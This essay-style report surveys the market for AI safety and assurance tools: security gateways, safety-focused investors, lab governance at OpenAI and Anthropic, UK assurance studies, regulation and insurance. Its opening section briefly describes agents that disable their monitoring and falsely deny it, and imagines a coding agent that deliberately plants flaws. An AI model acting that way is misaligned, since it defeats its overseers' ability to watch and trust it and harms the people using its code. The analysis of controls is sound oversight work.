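Security products could also protect people from a misaligned agent. Lee Klarich, the product chief at Palo Alto Networks, calls AI agents "the ultimate insiders" in Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Koi, adds AI agent endpoint security*. Companies have long had to guard against employees who misuse their access. Many of their precautions work whether the employee is dishonest, careless or the victim of a stolen password, because they limit what the account can do.

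According to GovCon Wire, by 2026 Prisma AIRS could find agents on a customer's systems, scan them for weaknesses and run test attacks on them, and a gateway was being added. The table shows how much functions like these would help if the agent itself were the problem.

| Function | Why a security department buys it | Value against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | Employees install agents without approval | Moderate: nobody can restrict an agent they don't know about |
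| Limiting permissions | A hijacked agent can do less damage | High: the limits work whatever the agent's aims |
| Recording actions | Staff can investigate a breach | Moderate: helps afterwards if the agent cannot change the record |
| Filtering planted instructions | Outsiders try to take control of agents | Low: the harmful aim comes from the model, not from a message |
| Attack testing | Staff learn what outsiders can make an agent do | Low: an agent may behave differently when nobody is attacking it |
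| Scanning model files | A downloaded model may contain malicious code | Very low: a hidden aim does not look like malicious code |

OpenAI's cases of weakened monitoring show how permissions can help. An agent without permission to change the monitoring system cannot switch it off, whether it has misunderstood an instruction or wants to avoid being watched. A separate record of the agent's actions would also expose a false denial. Neither precaution requires knowing what the agent intended.

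Permissions do much less to prevent harm that an agent can cause while doing its job. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions, of which 600 exceed their permissions. A gateway that blocks 95% of those stops 570. Of the 430 harmful actions that still go ahead, 400 (93%) are within the agents' permissions. A coding agent that deliberately leaves a flaw in a program it was asked to write breaks no access rule. Catching this would take careful code review, tests for hidden aims or interpretability, and a CISO has no particular reason to buy these.

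Whom a security product protects also depends on who installs it. A customer's gateway protects that customer from the agents it uses, but it doesn't cover new models that laboratories run internally before customers have access. In the Medicare case, the agent belonged to OpenAI and the data belonged to the Australian government. Better controls at OpenAI would have protected outsiders, whose losses companies ordinarily undervalue when they set security budgets.

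AI labs and security vendors have begun to work together, so far mainly on cybersecurity. In 2026, CrowdStrike announced a coalition that includes OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce "frontier AI risk" through CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. The phrase could cover misalignment, but a security platform can address only risks that appear as suspicious activity on a computer or network.

Security tools may also encourage companies to take more risk. Palo Alto Networks promotes Prisma AIRS as helping businesses "confidently deploy AI-driven innovation", and a customer that trusts its protection may use more agents or give them wider access. If the tools halve each agent's chance of causing a serious accident but the customer then uses three times as many agents, it should expect 50% more serious accidents than before.

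## Attempts to enlarge the market for safety tools

Security departments have little reason to buy tests for hidden aims or dangerous abilities in AI models, and few other customers have a budget for them. Several investors have responded by backing safety companies on principle. The British government has tried to organise a market for AI assurance, and others hope that insurers or shareholders will push companies to buy assurance. The obstacle was a lack of investment if extra capital alone produces safety companies that last, and a lack of demand if they last only when a law or an insurer sends them customers.

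### Investors with a safety mission

Geoff Ralston, president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022, founded the Safe AI Fund. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares AI with air travel, which people use without worrying because decades of work have made it safe. He expects AI safety to grow as cybersecurity did, into an industry he values at $300 billion. In *Accelerating Safely*, he invites founders to pitch tools for alignment, interpretability, information security, forecasting and treaty negotiation.

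According to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, each startup gets $100,000 and weekly meetings with Ralston. In return, the fund receives shares at the next funding round, at a price that values the company at no more than $10 million, which gives it about 1% of the company. If two later rounds each sell 15% to new investors and a buyer then pays $250 million, the fund receives about $1.8 million, or 18 times its investment. A fund that invests such small amounts can profit from sales that a $500 million fund would ignore.

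But $100,000 may not pay one good engineer for a year. The startup soon needs other investors, and Ralston introduces it to them, but they still judge it by their own criteria. A hundred of these investments would cost $10 million, less than 2% of the funding New Market Pitch counted for safety startups in 2025. The fund can therefore help companies get started, but it can't remove an obstacle they face at Series B.

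The investments made by Ralston's fund show how broadly "safety" can be defined. Lucid Computing lets an organisation verify where in the world its AI is running. The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from attack. All three have customers who would themselves bear losses if something went wrong. Ralston accepts that misaligned systems and mass surveillance are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and wants public money for those problems.

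Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that launched its first fund in 2024, invests only in AI assurance, a term it interprets broadly. MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, a page for people who want to start such companies, includes energy, hardware and physical networking as well as evaluation and guardrails. DNV reports that Juniper's second fund began with investments in Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for sensitive data.

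DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, committed $2.5 million to that fund through its investment arm, DNV Ventures. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* justifies this kind of investment by claiming that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because companies can't trust them enough to expand them. DNV gives no source for the figure, and pilots also fail because they cost too much or don't work. DNV has a strategic reason to invest because it sells assurance and could use a startup's tools in its own inspections. If it did, the startup would gain a customer as well as capital, so its success wouldn't show that it had lacked only capital.

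Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has backed both safety tools and an AI laboratory, Anthropic. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that his investment company, Metaplanet, helped fund Sequent, a London startup that raised $2.2 million in November. Sequent's software searches for mathematical proofs that a program obeys its safety rules. Ten thousand tests of a payment program might miss the one case in which it pays twice, while a proof would cover every case if someone had written the right rule.

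Tallinn also led Anthropic's Series A round. Given Anthropic's current value, an investor who cares about safety could have made far more money by investing in an AI laboratory than in the tools that check its models.

It is too early to tell whether these investors' startups will last, since even successful startups often take most of a decade to go public. The best evidence so far is that Goodfire, the largest interpretability startup, raised its big rounds from ordinary venture firms, which suggests that a safety company with a large potential market doesn't need a special fund. A fairer test would compare the startups Ralston accepted with those he narrowly rejected. If the rejected startups found money elsewhere and did as well, his capital made little difference.

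### Whether revenue is a good guide to usefulness

One argument for safety companies is that customers give them feedback. A customer who renews a contract shows that a tool is useful to her, whereas a nonprofit can spend years on research that impresses donors but that nobody uses. Critics reply that revenue measures usefulness only to the person who pays. For example, if a startup earns $1 million from a test for data leaks and $50,000 from a test of whether models help people grow pathogens, it has a financial reason to drop the pathogen test, even if that test prevents more harm.

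Revenue is also a poor guide to quality when buyers can't tell a good guardrail from a bad one. The feedback argument is therefore strong for testing software that customers use every week but weak for protection against rare disasters.

Supporters also argue that companies can grow faster than research groups that rely on donors. Only a few large donors support AI safety, and research groups suffer when one disappears, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. A startup can approach hundreds of venture funds and pay its staff partly in shares. This argument is hard to dispute as long as customers eventually appear, but without them the startup will run out of money or switch to another product.

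Apollo Research may show which of these happens. It was first funded by donations and now has a venture investor. If businesses with ordinary agents offer to pay Apollo more than laboratories with dangerous models do, it will face the commercial pressure that one of its members warned Goodfire's future founder about in 2023.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic show about investors and missions

The most serious objection is that investors eventually change a company's purpose, and OpenAI is the usual example. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to benefit "humanity as a whole". In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money, kept the nonprofit in control and capped what investors and staff could earn.

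In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to overhaul its corporate structure. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change (Weiss, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, 2026). OpenAI adopted a revised structure in late 2025.

Weiss doubts that the original safeguards could have done much. Directors with no financial interest may control the votes, but investors control the money, cloud companies control the computing power, and founders have the knowledge. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

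OpenAI's history fits this argument. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board could not enforce its decision, although the dispute was not simply about safety.

Profit caps have different weaknesses. OpenAI let its first investors earn up to 100 times their money, far more than venture investors usually aim for, so the cap left almost all of the usual profit motive in place. Weiss adds that large technology companies often invest for other reasons, such as early access to a model. A cloud provider can also earn money by selling computing power to the laboratory, no matter how low the cap on its shares is.

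A cap on returns can make an investor less patient. Suppose a stake will be worth $100 million if a laboratory releases its model now. If the laboratory spends another year on testing, two outcomes are equally likely. Customers may come to trust the model, making the stake worth $300 million, or a rival may take the market, making it worth nothing. An investor without a cap expects $150 million from waiting and supports the delay. With a cap of $120 million, waiting is worth $60 million on average, so the investor prefers an immediate release.

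Weiss concludes that unusual corporate structures offer fragile protection and may deter investors and staff. Anthropic is a partial counterexample because it attracted huge investments despite having such a structure. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits, and it gives extensive control to a trust run by people with no financial stake. Weiss accepts that a few elite startups can withstand the drawbacks of such a structure but thinks the typical AI startup can't.

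People looking at the same facts disagree over whether Anthropic has kept to its mission. Its defenders point out that it refused to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. Its critics reply that a company founded to make AI safe now trains some of the most capable models in the world and pushes its rivals to go faster. Anthropic's record can't settle the argument because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the company.

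Fiddler AI, which moved from explanation tools to security tools, is a better precedent for a company that sells safety tools than either laboratory. Training leading models takes tens of billions of dollars, which gives investors enormous leverage over the laboratories, while a guardrail startup may need $20 million. Customers may have influenced Fiddler's move as much as investors did.

### How Britain counted its assurance companies

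The British government has concentrated on demand. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the most detailed study of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The study combines four pieces of research: economists' estimate of the market's size, a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior executives, and focus groups with 35 members of the public.

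The economists counted 524 companies that supply AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees. Together the companies produce £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus what they buy from other businesses.

| Type of supplier | Number in the UK |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified companies that also sell other services | 182 |
| Specialist assurance companies | 84 |
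| Companies that assure the AI they use themselves | 33 |

These figures support the in-house explanation. Developers are the largest group, and DSIT suggests this is because they know how their models work and outsiders often can't get access. Specialists produce only £360 million, or 36% of the total. That averages £4.3 million each, but most are small, so a few larger ones probably account for much of it. An earlier government study found only 17 specialists in 2023, but the rise to 84 may partly reflect a more thorough search.

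The survey also found weak demand. Only 44% of the business leaders felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with existing British rules. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 35% knew of red teaming. Most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations. Members of the public said they would not trust checks carried out only by a profit-seeking developer. They didn't want technical detail, and looked instead for familiar brands and certification marks.

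Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* names four barriers to growth: buyers and sellers have unequal information, some benefits go to third parties, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate. A shortage of venture capital is not among them, and DSIT lists high venture investment as one of the UK's advantages. This is good evidence that investors are not neglecting the market, although a study based mainly on customers' answers could miss startups that closed because nobody would fund them.

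### Why the forecasts differ so much

In the foreword to DSIT's study, the minister wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035 "if action is taken". But the economists expected the market to reach that size if it kept growing as it had for five years, even if many of the barriers remained. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much government action would add.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the forecast to £18.8 billion, this time on the condition that Britain removes barriers to AI use in general. The extra £12 billion would come from customers who adopt AI and then need someone to check it, so the new forecast also depends on demand.

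The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published an even more optimistic forecast in a paper by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

| Forecast | Market | Year | Size | Annual growth needed from £1.01 billion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2024 | UK | 2035 | £6.53 billion | 18% |
| DSIT, 2025 | UK | 2035 | £18.8 billion | 30% |
| Social Market Foundation | UK | 2030 | Over £18 billion | 62% |
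| Social Market Foundation | World | 2030 | $276 billion | – |

The growth rate for the Social Market Foundation's UK forecast depends on the foundation measuring value in the same way as DSIT, which it may not. The forecast is still very ambitious, because AI assurance would have to grow within six years to more than four times the current size of UK cybersecurity assurance, a much older business worth nearly £4 billion. The global forecast of $276 billion is 1.5 times one estimate that DSIT cites for the entire AI industry in 2024, $184 billion. If safety took 5% to 9% of AI spending, as Goodfire's founder once predicted, customers would have to spend between $3.1 trillion and $5.5 trillion on AI for the safety market to reach that size.

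Forecasts like these also change as people repeat them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the government's roadmap as forecasting nearly £20 billion by 2030, but the roadmap's date is 2035. An investor who relied on the earlier date would expect customers to arrive in time for an early exit.

Research on defence and security is less encouraging. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), which introduces the research from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, reports that several factors limit both the supply of assurance and the demand for it. Armed forces have obvious reasons to check an AI system before they rely on it in a critical mission. If even they buy little assurance, the importance of a risk doesn't guarantee a market. Defence is also a thin market, because the government is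 nearly the only customer.

### What the British government did next

DSIT published its roadmap in September 2025, after promising it by the end of 2024. It committed the UK government to an innovation fund, a list of the skills that assurers need, and a consortium to develop an assurance profession. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million, which would be about £21,000 for each of the 524 suppliers if divided equally.

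Progress has been slow. The consortium launched in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The innovation fund also includes a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards. A year after the roadmap, the centre was still deciding which testing problems to tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, describes its call for evidence to help make that decision, which was open until October.

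Better measurement could still help the market more than its small budget suggests. If an insurer's AI claims agent passes a test on 500 old claims, a hospital can't tell how the same agent would handle the hospital's records. Standard ways to report uncertainty would let buyers compare products. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* also points to a shortage of assurers, since they have no professional body, agreed standard of competence or clear career path.

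The Social Market Foundation had asked for stronger measures. Its recommendations included a three-year plan for mandatory assurance standards, £10 million of seed funding and £50 million of payments that developers would receive only after reaching a technical goal. As with a signed customer order, developers would know in advance that they would be paid if they succeeded.

Suppose a tool that detects hidden aims in AI models would cost £2 million to develop, has an even chance of working, and would bring in £1 million if it did. The expected income is £500,000, so no sensible investor would fund it. If the government offered a £5 million prize for success, the expected income would rise to £3 million and the project would be worth funding. The government would pay nothing if the tool failed, but officials would have to define success, which is difficult when nobody has a reliable way to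 measure hidden aims.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to act as a customer too. Under their proposal, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests leading models, would help set requirements for assurance in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify companies that met them, and public bodies could buy from a list of these companies. The certificate might also help the companies win private contracts.

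Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal shows how public support can both help and hurt startups. They expect Inspect, an evaluation framework that AISI gives away, to make starting an assurance company much cheaper. But it will also make similar software harder to sell.

### When rules create customers

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes demand for independent checks to regulation, liability and market expectations. DSIT cites a study by British regulators which found that more British users of assurance were looking to foreign laws, including the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when choosing what to buy.

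A law creates customers for safety tools only if companies believe its deadline will hold. The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. A company that has set aside £100,000 for an assessment then has good reason to wait, because the standards may change and it may have to pay for a second assessment. A startup that has hired assessors still has to pay them during the delay. DSIT's economists found that uncertainty about future rules was already holding back the British market in 2024.

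In the same year, the British government announced plans to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By November 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model. They describe how the White House asked American laboratories that autumn to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. A private testing company that depended on early access could lose its main business in the same way.

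Regulation could plausibly increase demand for safety tools, but Britain hasn't tested this because its government has mostly offered advice and modest funding. Higher sales of the tools would not prove that AI products had become safer, since in Laufer and colleagues' model a weak rule makes the developer do less on safety.

### When insurance makes companies buy safety tools

Insurance could create demand for safety tools without a new law for every product. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost it $5 million in damages. The expected loss is $100,000, and an insurer charges $130,000 to cover it. A $40,000 guardrail would halve the risk. But once the company is insured, the insurer pays for accidents, so the company gains nothing from the guardrail and may not buy it. If the insurer halves the premium for customers that install the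 guardrail, the company saves $65,000 on its premium and buys the guardrail.

The insurer may also judge guardrails better than its customers can. A hospital that has had no accidents can't tell whether its guardrail is the reason, but an insurer with a thousand customers can compare accident rates among those that use different products. It could refuse discounts for guardrails that don't work, and suppliers whose guardrails do work would then earn more than the others.

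Insurers need reliable tests before they can set discounts, but the companies that could develop those tests are waiting for insurers to create demand. For this reason, Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for assurance, though it expects the two to support each other eventually. The AI Underwriting Company, which Ralston's fund backed, is trying to build the standards that insurers need. If it succeeds, a small amount of capital will have helped create demand for other companies' tools.

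Insurers can pressure companies to reduce only the losses that those companies would have to pay for. Partnership on AI expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability. If the people harmed can't sue, a developer has no liability to insure and therefore no premium to reduce.

Accidents must also be fairly independent. If an insurer covers a thousand companies like the one in the example, it collects $130 million a year in premiums and can expect about 20 claims, worth $100 million. But if all thousand use the same model and a flaw in that model causes an accident at each company, the claims come to $5 billion, more than 38 years of premiums. The insurer would probably respond by excluding such events or limiting what it pays. It would then have little reason to ask for tests that might prevent the largest disasters.

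### What investors could ask companies to disclose

Investors could also create demand by asking companies for evidence of independent checks. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that assurance can show investors that a company has reduced its risk of an expensive failure. If 100 venture funds each required their 40 startups to buy a $50,000 test every year, testing companies would gain $200 million in annual sales.

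Large investors have a further reason to ask AI developers for safety tests, because they may bear some of the losses that a developer ignores. A pension fund, for example, may own shares in a developer and in the banks and hospitals that use its agents. Suppose a $2 million test would save the developer $1 million in expected losses and the other companies $5 million. The developer would skip the test, but a fund that owned 1% of all the companies would gain $40,000 from it. That may not cover the cost of finding out which tests to ask for.

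Venture funds would find it hard to act alone because a founder with several offers can choose an investor who asks for less. The demand would work better if pension funds and other limited partners imposed it on every venture firm they backed. Someone would also have to evaluate the results, and few of the venture investors in Fehlinger's survey thought their firms were good at assessing AI risk. An investor who checks only that a certificate exists gives startups a reason to buy the cheapest one.
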